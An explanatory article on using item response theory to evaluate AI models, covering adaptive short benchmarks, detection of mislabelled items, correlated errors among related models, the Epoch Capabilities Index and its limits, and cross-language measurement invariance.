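AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. If a model corresponds to a country, each of its runs through the test corresponds to a student. Sampling error then comes from the variation between runs, and researchers can make it as small as they like by adding runs. But runs of the same model have no family backgrounds or schools, so a latent regression has no variables from which to predict proficiency. Plausible values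 would describe how much proficiency varies from run to run, which is probably very little.

This analogy suits measuring how reliably one model performs, but it doesn't help with calibration. If a model fails an item in all of 1,000 runs, we learn that this model can't solve it, but little about how hard the item is for other models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) likewise point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeating a question to one model may reduce noise but adds no new test-takers.

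If a model corresponds to a student, the population is a set of models, and sampling error depends on which models are in the set. PISA samples from a list of a country's schools, but nobody has a list of all AI models. It also isn't clear what such a list should contain, since many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of others. To calculate sampling weights, researchers would have to determine how many models each copy represents.

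The background variables could be a model's developer, size and release date. A latent regression would pull each model's score towards the average of similar models. That would be acceptable for comparing groups, such as American and Chinese models, but unfair in a ranking of individual models, which is what most leaderboard readers want.

A model's background affects its estimated score more when the test is short. Suppose the scores of models with the same background have a standard deviation of 80 points. After 1,000 items of suitable difficulty, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points, and its background would get less than 1% of the weight. After ten items, the standard error is 63 points, and the background would get 38%. Models don't get tired and can answer thousands of items, so researchers can usually do without background data and plausible values. Nearly all the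 published work treats models as students.

### Shorter tests

Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied item response theory to machine learning classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, in papers from 2016 and 2019. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) extends the idea to AI systems in general, with tasks as the items and systems as the respondents.

With large language models, the main motive for using item response theory became saving time, because running a full benchmark can take days. Both tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) and metabench (Kipnis and colleagues, 2025) used the theory to cut leaderboards to between 1% and 3% of their items, as Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues note in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026).

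*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes how tinyBenchmarks and metabench choose items. tinyBenchmarks estimates every item's parameters from the answers of existing models, then groups items with similar parameters. A new model answers one item from each group. The method uses these answers to estimate the model's ability, θ, and predicts its chance of success on each item it skipped. It then combines these predictions with a weighted average of the model's scores on the items it answered. metabench divides the range of θ into sections and picks the most informative item for each.

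Both methods give every model the same short test. An adaptive test instead chooses the next item after each answer, using the item's information. Under the two-parameter model, leaving out the constant D, this is

I = a² × P(1 − P)

An item with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25 units of information about a model whose proficiency equals the item's difficulty. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit, as much as four of the weaker items, but only 0.07 if its difficulty is two units above the model's proficiency. The program therefore selects items with high discrimination and a difficulty close to the current estimate of θ.

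Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested this approach on six benchmarks, including MMLU. They calibrated the items on 102 models from a public leaderboard, then followed six other models through training, testing each at 61 to 94 stages. To separate the effect of item response theory from that of adaptive selection, they compared three methods:

| | Random items, percent correct | Random items, θ | Adaptive items, θ |
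|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank, 10 items | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Error in predicted rank, 500 items | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation, 10 items | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation, 500 items | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

For the first two rows, a model's result on one benchmark was used to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. HellaSwag, for example, was paired with WinoGrande because both test common sense. Fluctuation measures how much the score rises and falls during training, and a steadily rising score would have a value of about 1.

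With ten items, both item response theory and adaptive selection helped a lot. With 500 items, neither made much difference to the predicted ranks, but adaptive selection still halved the fluctuation. The older methods did badly. On tests of 100 items, tinyBenchmarks had a fluctuation of 30.5, against 19.8 for the percentage correct on random items and 6.1 for the adaptive test. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that earlier critics were right about the older methods but wrong to blame item response theory.

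These results come from models still in training, none larger than 65 billion parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that short tests can also work for finished models. They collected answers from 192 chat models to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks, most of which test whether a model refuses harmful requests. They calibrated the items on three-quarters of the models and tried the short tests on the rest. For several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate the full score, which reduced the cost by 97% to 99%.

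### Predicting answers the analysts held back

Another way to check a fitted model is to hide some of the answers and predict them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues did this in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2026) for 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate each AI model's θ and another to estimate four parameters for each item: difficulty, discrimination, a floor for guessing, and a ceiling for items that even strong models sometimes fail. A formula combines these estimates into the probability of a correct answer. PSN-IRT predicted 80% of the hidden answers correctly, compared with 72% for the same formula with standard maximum-likelihood estimation.

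However, the study included only 12 AI models, so each item had at most 12 answers for estimating four parameters, compared with more than 250 answers per country in PISA. Zhou and colleagues found many items with unusually high guessing floors and suggest that some may have leaked into the models' training data. But only four of the 12 models were weak, too few to estimate a guessing floor. If four models guess independently on a question with four options, at least three will get it right 5% of the time. On MMLU alone, that would happen with about 700 of the 14,042 items.

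The same problem affects their most striking result. They selected 1,000 highly informative items and used them to rank the stronger models. This ranking agreed much better with human preferences than one based on all the items, with a Kendall correlation of 0.90 instead of 0.24. Kendall's measure compares every pair of models, and the exact figures match a ranking of seven models, which has 21 pairs. The selected items would then have put 20 pairs in the same order as human preferences, and the full set 13. This is thin evidence, because moving one model by a few places can change several pairs at once. The analysts had also chosen the items using answers from the same models.

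Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*) used a much larger collection, with 172 AI models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. They hid a fifth of the answers and fitted a Rasch model with a single θ per AI model to the rest. For a random pair of hidden answers, one correct and one wrong, the Rasch model gives the correct answer the higher probability of being correct 83% of the time. With a separate θ for each dataset, the figure rises to 87%. Adding discrimination and guessing parameters brought no improvement, probably because there were too few test-takers to estimate them well.

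Truong and colleagues see the 83% as a sign that one proficiency explains performance across all the datasets well. But they also found that much of the predictive power came from the items' difficulty rather than the models' proficiency. Many answers can be predicted just by knowing which questions are easy and which are hard. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a single θ is enough, and the improvement with separate values suggests that a single θ misses something.

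Calibrating a new item, which includes estimating its difficulty, normally requires answers from many models. Truong and colleagues trained a program to predict the difficulty from the item's text, which they call *amortized calibration*, and report that it works about as well as the normal method. The program learned from the answers of existing models, so it predicts how difficult an item is for those models. They also trained a language model to write new questions of a requested difficulty.

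### Finding faulty items

Item response theory can also reveal errors in a benchmark's answer key. Suppose the right answer is C but the key lists B. Strong models choose C and lose the point, while weak models guess and sometimes choose B. The probability of being marked correct on that item then falls as proficiency rises.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for mislabelled items by fitting two curves to each of 20,986 items, using the answers of 114 models. In the first curve, the chance of success approaches 100% for very strong models, and in the second it falls to zero. The better the second curve fitted compared with the first, the more suspicious the item was. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. Some of the errors came from older benchmarks that the developers had copied without checking.

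Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to decide which labels were wrong, based on the judgements of several strong models. If these models make the same mistake, a correct label can look like an error. Item response theory improved only slightly on a much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, which was right for 91.5% of its top 200 items.

Adaptive tests leave out many faulty items even without a separate check for errors, because such items usually distinguish poorly between stronger and weaker models. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiment, 100 MMLU items chosen at random included 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 when the items were chosen adaptively.

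### Why predicting a total is weaker evidence than measuring a capability

A short test that reproduces a benchmark's total score also reproduces the benchmark's faults. Suppose a developer has trained a model on all the questions and answers of a mathematics benchmark. The model scores 98%, and a well-chosen set of 50 items predicts this almost perfectly, but neither the score nor the prediction measures how well the model would do on new problems.

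The safety benchmarks are a real example. HarmBench rewards models for refusing harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard rewards them for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model could raise its HarmBench score by refusing almost everything, and its score on a ten-item version of HarmBench would rise too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between proficiency on HarmBench and proficiency on OR-Bench-Hard. They needed three proficiencies to describe the eight benchmarks, and concluded that a single safety score was not enough.

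A method can predict benchmark totals accurately without estimating a proficiency, θ. Bowyer and colleagues used a form of regression that gives weights to individual items and pairs of items and contains no θ. With 30 models to learn from and 5% of the items, it had smaller errors than the methods based on item response theory. Predictions also improved when they kept the items that tinyBenchmarks had chosen and replaced only its formula with regression. If a method without θ predicts totals better, good predictions can't be evidence that θ measures something real.

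Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of different benchmarks is more convincing, because a model's θ on one test had to predict its rank on another. Even so, the prediction could succeed for the wrong reason, for example if some models are better at multiple-choice questions. The definition of proficiency also matters. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with the same percentage correct can get different values of θ if their mistakes fall on items with different discriminations. Which model is more capable depends on whether weighting items by discrimination is justified, and the fit alone can't show that.

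We can at least check whether a single proficiency accounts for the answers. Takayama and Shimizu checked this for MMLU, with a separate scale for each of its 57 subjects. In high school psychology, the strongest pattern in the correlations between items explained 64% of the variation and was about 13 times as strong as the next one. In abstract algebra, it explained 26% and was only 1.7 times as strong. A single θ therefore summarizes the models' answers much better in psychology than in algebra.

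### Too few test-takers

A typical PISA country tests thousands of students on a few hundred items, whereas AI evaluations have thousands of items and few models. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of evaluation results, had item-level answers from only 69 models for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

The last column of this table gives the smallest standard error an item's estimated difficulty could have under the Rasch model. Real errors are larger, because this minimum assumes that every AI model's proficiency is known and exactly matches the item's difficulty.

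| | AI models | Items | Minimum standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 | 41,871 | 0.58 |
| *Every Eval Ever*, GPQA Diamond | 69 | 198 | 0.24 |
| Land and Bikel | 114 | 20,986 | 0.19 |
| Truong and colleagues | 172 | 217,268 | 0.15 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 | 5,255 | 0.14 |

To halve the error, researchers need four times as many models. Adding items doesn't help, because each new item brings its own unknown difficulty.

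Discrimination is even harder to estimate. Suppose the five strongest of ten models solve an item and the five weakest fail it. A steeper curve always fits these answers better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Among thousands of items, some will by chance separate the models almost perfectly.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how serious this is. They split their models into two random halves, calibrated the items on each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. The figures rose to 68% and 76% when the researchers added *priors*, assumptions that make extreme values less likely unless the data strongly support them.

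Such errors affect adaptive tests most, because these tests select the items that appear to discriminate best. Information depends on the square of the discrimination, so an item that keeps 28% of its discrimination provides at most about 8% of the expected information, and one that keeps 68% provides less than half. The standard error from a short adaptive test can therefore be much too small, although the test may still rank the models well.

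In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested when the results are reliable by simulating answers with known true values. They derived the item parameters and the spread of proficiency from six real benchmarks and compared four estimation methods, including the type of neural network that Zhou and colleagues use, under 18,000 conditions. The classical methods sometimes failed on very large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle them, but their rankings and item parameters were sometimes unreliable when there were few models or when proficiency didn't follow a bell curve. Proficiency often departs from a bell curve in real collections of models, such as Zhou and colleagues' set of eight strong models and four weak ones.

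### Models that make the same mistakes

Takayama and Shimizu had plenty of test-takers, with 6,544 entries from two leaderboards. Their simulations confirm that errors in the item parameters shrink with the square root of the number of models. This calculation assumes that the models' answers are independent, but many models share ancestors and training data.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards:

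| | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company, between models with the same basic architecture, and between more accurate models, even unrelated ones. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

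The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but some reflect a common misconception, and unrelated students would choose them too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the answers of each pair of models with the other models' wrong answers to the same question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for models' preference for certain answer positions, but its comparison of GPT and Claude models covers only 46 questions, too few for a firm result.

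Kim and colleagues' measure also doesn't quite capture what matters for calibration, because an analysis of right and wrong answers ignores which wrong option a model chose. The standard errors from such an analysis are too small if related models fail the same items more often than their proficiency and the items' difficulty would predict. Takayama and Shimizu found signs of a family effect. In one subject, many models derived from the French company Mistral's models had a different average result from other models with the same estimated θ.

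Related models add less information than unrelated ones, like PISA students from the same school. If n models belong to families of m members each, and the unexplained parts of their answers have a correlation of ρ within families, they provide as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Suppose there are 200 models in 20 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3. They are then worth only 54 independent models, and the minimum standard error of an item's difficulty rises from 0.14 to 0.27. The 0.3 is only an assumption, and unrelated models may share mistakes as well, which would reduce the number further.

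A large family of related models can also shift the estimated difficulties of items. Suppose 40 of 100 equally proficient models are slightly modified copies of one original. On one item, half of the other 60 models succeed, but all 40 copies fail because the original learned something false. Overall, 30% of the models succeed, so the item appears 0.85 units harder than it is for the models outside the family.

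To limit such effects, Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was below 0.8. This removes near-copies but doesn't make the remaining models independent, and the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. Part of any such correlation is harmless, since even unrelated models tend to succeed on easy items and fail on hard ones.

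### When the calibration models change

Item difficulties also depend on which models the analysts use for calibration. Suppose one analyst calibrates a benchmark of calculation and knowledge items on older models that answer immediately, and another calibrates it on newer models that reason before answering. Each analyst sets the average proficiency of their models to zero. For simplicity, the models within each set are equally proficient.

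| | Older models correct | Difficulty | Newer models correct | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation items | 30% | 0.85 | 90% | −2.20 |
| Knowledge items | 60% | −0.41 | 70% | −0.85 |

Both kinds of item look easier in the second calibration, partly because the newer models are better. That alone would not be a problem, since the zero of the scale is arbitrary. But the order of difficulty has also reversed, with calculation items about 1.25 units harder than knowledge items for the older models and 1.35 units easier for the newer ones. No choice of zero can remove this difference.

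Suppose two more models take short tests. Model K answers half of a set of calculation items correctly, and model L answers half of a set of knowledge items correctly. K is 1.25 units ahead of L with the first analyst's difficulties, but 1.35 units behind with the second analyst's. If both models had answered all the same items, the Rasch model would have ranked them by their number of correct answers with either set of difficulties. The choice of calibration models therefore matters most when the test-takers answer different items, as in adaptive testing.

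*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes this dependence on the population as a basic limitation of item response theory. The limitation applies to students too, but PISA calibrates its items on samples from defined populations, while a leaderboard contains whatever models people submitted.

Takayama and Shimizu's results for high school mathematics may be an example. Of the 270 items, 121 had a discrimination of zero, so they didn't separate better models from worse ones. Most of the data came from a leaderboard that recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer option immediately after reading the question, with no opportunity to work out the answer. The same items might discriminate well among models that work out the answer first.

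New models cause a further problem if they are better than every model in the calibration set. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test would soon give these items to a much stronger model, but their estimated difficulties wouldn't show which are harder. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the calibration with answers from newer models.

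Each update can move the scale, so analysts have to link the new results to the old ones, as they do between rounds of PISA. One advantage of AI models is that researchers who have kept an unchanged copy of an old model can give it the new test, whereas the 15-year-olds of 2015 have changed since then.

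## Can many benchmarks be combined into one AI capability scale?

To calibrate single items, analysts need each model's answers to individual questions, but for many benchmarks only total scores are available. The research group Epoch AI uses those totals in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts AI models from 2023 onwards on one scale, although many of them never took the same tests. The ECI is the closest thing AI has to a PISA scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch staff wrote with two Google DeepMind researchers and which Google DeepMind funded.

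### One curve per benchmark

The index gives each benchmark a single curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the two-parameter model. If C is 160, D is 150 and α is 0.1, then α(C − D) is 1 and the expected score is 73%. On the same benchmark, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, and one with 140 would score 27%.

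According to Ho and colleagues, a benchmark's slope reflects how much its tasks vary in difficulty, which differs from what an item's discrimination means. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. If easy and hard tasks are mixed, the score rises slowly as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

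| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

### Linking through shared test-takers

PISA links its test forms through shared questions, but AI benchmarks rarely share questions, so Epoch links them through models tested on several benchmarks. Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 0.1, and a group of equally capable models scores 60% on the old one and 27% on the new one. By the formula, these models are 4 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 14 points harder. Epoch can then compare a model tested only on the old benchmark with one tested only on the new one.

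This works only if the linking models are equally good at both benchmarks. Suppose they had been trained specifically for the old one and scored 70% on it. The new benchmark would then seem 18 points harder, and models tested only on the new one would score about 4 points too high relative to models tested only on the old one, even if the developers of those models had done nothing wrong.

The index also differs from PISA in other ways:

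| | PISA | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| What has a difficulty | each item | each benchmark |
| Data | single answers | proportion correct |
| Links between tests | shared items | models with several scores |
| Who takes which test | largely random | depends on what developers and evaluators ran |
| Testing conditions | standardised | vary between sources |
| Test-takers | representative samples of students | mostly well-known models |
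| Reference points | average and spread of OECD students | two AI models |

The index uses only the proportion of questions each model answered correctly, so it can't show whether some questions were unusually hard for one model. Two models that both score 60% may have solved different questions. A benchmark's weight also depends on how its creators grouped the questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though no answers changed. They accepted these limitations because overall scores are available for many more benchmarks than question-level results are, which lets the scale cover a much wider range of difficulty.

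### How Epoch fits the index

Epoch now estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using a Bayesian model. It starts with broad assumptions about the values and uses the scores to work out how probable each value is. An AI model's published ECI is the mean of the resulting distribution, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The estimate doesn't take into account the AI model's developer, size or release date, whereas PISA's estimates do take into account a student's background.

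The Bayesian model also allows benchmark scores to scatter around the curve. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation of this scatter is

2s√(μ(1 − μ))

where s is the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%, which the program estimates for each benchmark. Suppose s is 10 percentage points and the slope is 0.1. At an expected score of 50%, the scatter corresponds to an error of 4 index points. At 98%, the scatter is only 2.8 percentage points, but the curve is so flat that this corresponds to 14 index points. A score near 98% therefore gets roughly a thirteenth of the weight of one near 50%. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after rescaling, lie between 10% and 90%.

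Epoch fixes the scale's zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium reasoning) at 150. These two scores therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

### What the Rosetta Stone paper found

In the original paper, Ho and colleagues fitted the same curve by least squares, a simpler method that minimises the squared errors. They used a different unit, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so one of their units equals about 24 index points.

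The analysts first compared the actual scores with those the formula gives. On average, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results and 71% on those with more than 25. This is a fairly easy test, because the analysts had used the same scores to fit the curves. Some of the errors also followed a pattern. Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. This suggests that one number leaves out a second kind of ability.

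Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with random selections of the benchmarks. The leading models improved by 0.54 units a year in the median repetition, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark used to set the scale's zero and unit also made little difference. No single benchmark therefore determines the trend. But random selections can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

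They also forecast that the best models, gaining 0.55 units a year (about 13 index points), would reach 4.4 units (about 190 on today's index) in October 2028. They converted this to the *time horizon* measured by the research organisation METR, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. The result was 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The same method would have slightly underestimated progress if applied at the start of September 2024, just before the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

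The researchers also used the scale for a third purpose, to estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. Their central estimate was a sixfold reduction per year, but this depends on how much capability rises with computation, which they could measure in only three families of Meta's Llama models. Depending on the family, the estimates ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction per year.

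### Has progress accelerated?

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could give early warning of a sudden acceleration. When they simulated models whose rate of progress doubled, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time. If progress really doubled its pace in one period out of five and the method never missed it, about 60% of its alarms would still be false. The researchers recommend treating an alarm only as a reason to investigate further.

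In the real data, they found that progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each predicted later results. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index, two separate lines described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

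Finding the same break in three measures makes it less likely to be spurious, but the measures overlap in content. Epoch AI notes that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have focused their training. Progress may not have accelerated as much in other areas. The same caveat applies to describing the ECI as a measure of "general capability".

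### The latest scores

Epoch AI published these figures, among many others, using data from 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96 | 86–103 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157 | 155–160 |
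| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161 | 159–164 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |

The intervals are wide for early models, which are far from both reference models and have few results. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models without step-by-step reasoning.

Newer models have since taken the lead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then took the top two places. The September trend line predicts a leading score of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174.

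### What a gap of five or ten points means

Ten points is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At the current pace, the best models gain 5 points in about four months and 10 points in about nine. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, though this relationship may not last.

A gain on the capability scale raises some benchmark scores more than others. For a model that scores 50% on WeirdML, 5 more points on the scale would raise the expected score to 60%, and 10 more would raise it to 69%. For a model that scores 50% on ARC-AGI, the same gains would raise it to 74% and 89%. On a benchmark that the model had almost mastered, neither gain would noticeably change the score.

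A model with a higher overall score can still be worse at some things. GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but Lee reports that it was 3 points behind in software engineering, with 164 to Fable's 167. In mathematics Astra scored 170, which means it did as well on the mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with an overall score of 170.

Small gaps may be due to chance. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were half a point apart, and both had intervals from about 159 to 165. We can't test this gap the way we would test one between two PISA countries, because that test assumes independent errors. Both models' intervals describe their distance from the same two reference models, so the models share part of their error, and the shared part cancels out when they are compared. The published intervals don't show how large the shared part is.

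### Are the intervals equal?

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, a 10-point gain always multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers on a given benchmark by the same factor. With a slope of 0.1, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that answers 50% of a benchmark's questions correctly would answer 73% correctly after gaining 10 points and 88% after gaining 20.

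These two steps are equal on the S-shaped curve, but on a straight line the step from 73% to 88% is only about two-thirds as large as the step from 50% to 73%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted about as well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve, so the data don't show which version is right.

*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, makes a similar objection by comparing the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The overlap between benchmarks limits the choice of scale somewhat, because one type of curve has to fit both easy and hard benchmarks. But nobody has an independent measure of capability to check the result against. According to Ho and colleagues, for example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was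 over one and a half times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found it less impressive. They suggest that people had got used to the models released in between, or that the estimates for the oldest models are unreliable.

The claim that progress has been linear since 2024 therefore depends on the curve too, though the order of the models depends on it much less.

### When benchmarks saturate

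The index can outlast any single benchmark, as long as harder benchmarks replace those that saturate and some models have been tested on both the old and the new ones. The replacements have to come quickly. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues named FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems, as an example of a very difficult benchmark. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scores 98% on it. If the benchmark's slope were 0.1, the difference between 98% and 99% would correspond to 7 index points, and a few errors in the answer key could cause that difference. Because the index requires four scores in the middle range, a model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would get no index score.

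New benchmarks have the opposite problem. Nearly all models score close to zero at first, so the results show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The first models to do well on them may then get capability scores that are too high until more results arrive.

PISA protects its trends by keeping the parameters of old items. Epoch AI re-estimates everything whenever it adds data, so a model's score can change even though the model hasn't. In an earlier version of the index, with 147 models and 39 benchmarks, Epoch gave the July 2025 version of Kimi K2 a score of 134.9. By September 2026 the same model had a score of 140.6, with an interval of 137 to 142, which excludes the earlier score. Llama 2-70B fell from 116.8 to 113.6. These changes don't matter when all the scores come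 from the same version of the index. Anyone who compares scores from different versions needs an equivalent of PISA's link error, which the models' published intervals don't include.

### Disputes about the choice and weighting of benchmarks

Experts decide how much of PISA's mathematics test should be about algebra, but nobody makes such a decision for the ECI. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and the statistical model determines their influence. Ho and colleagues' 38 benchmarks included at least four on mathematics but only one on creative writing. Epoch AI's *FAQ* defends the statistical weighting on the grounds that some benchmarks "carry the most signal" and that success on hard benchmarks reveals more about general capability. Robitzsch's objection to the two-parameter model also applies here, because a benchmark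 can be informative about the other benchmarks without being important for what people want to measure.

Another index can rank the same models differently. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also combines several tests, and MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the firm's index, by 66 to 61. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on that index, while Epoch had it 4 points ahead. Epoch addresses this by publishing separate scores for areas such as mathematics and software engineering. Ho and colleagues add that users can apply the method to their own selection of benchmarks or give more weight to the ones they trust.

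Selective reporting can also inflate a model's score. Suppose a model's results on ten benchmarks scatter by 4 index points around its true capability, and its developer publishes only the best five. Their average would be about 3 points too high. PISA avoids this because students don't choose their booklets. Epoch AI acknowledges the risk and reduces it by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. This helps most for models with many such results.

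Developers can also train models specifically for well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by estimating capabilities twice, once from nine recent benchmarks that leading developers had used in their announcements and once from ten that they hadn't. The first set gave scores 0.12 units higher on average, or about 3 index points. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences almost as large, so the result was not statistically significant. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test can't rule out an effect of 3 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch also sees some evidence that developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively. The index may therefore understate how far these models trail the others.

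Even without such training, success on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work. Hong tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of the index. Epoch wants to add more benchmarks that reflect the complexity of real tasks, which would change both what the index measures and how well it measures it.

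## Do questions work the same way for different AI systems, and for AI and people?

Item response models for AI, such as Epoch's index, give each question or benchmark a single difficulty for all AI systems. This is fair only if the question or benchmark works the same way for every system, a condition called measurement invariance. PISA's analysts check this condition for every item in every country, but researchers have only recently begun to check it for AI. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggested searching leaderboard data for groups of models that respond differently to the same question, and most studies of this kind date from 2026.

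### The same questions in different languages

Translated questions allow a direct test, because the same AI models can answer every version. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used two translated benchmarks in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 questions in each of seven languages. About a hundred fairly small AI models took each benchmark. The researchers fitted one-, two- and three-parameter item response models separately in each language, then compared the item rankings across languages.

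They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every language ranks the items identically. These are the results for the three-parameter model, with the value that unrelated rankings would give on average:

| | MGSM | Global MMLU (six subject areas) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.52 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Guessing floor | 0.41 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.18 | 0.17–0.28 |
| Unrelated rankings | 0.09 | 0.14 |

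An item's difficulty carries over from one language to another to some extent. On MGSM, the average correlation between item difficulties in two languages was 0.47. Discrimination, which is how well an item separates strong from weak models, hardly carries over at all, so an item that discriminates well in English may not do so in Swahili.

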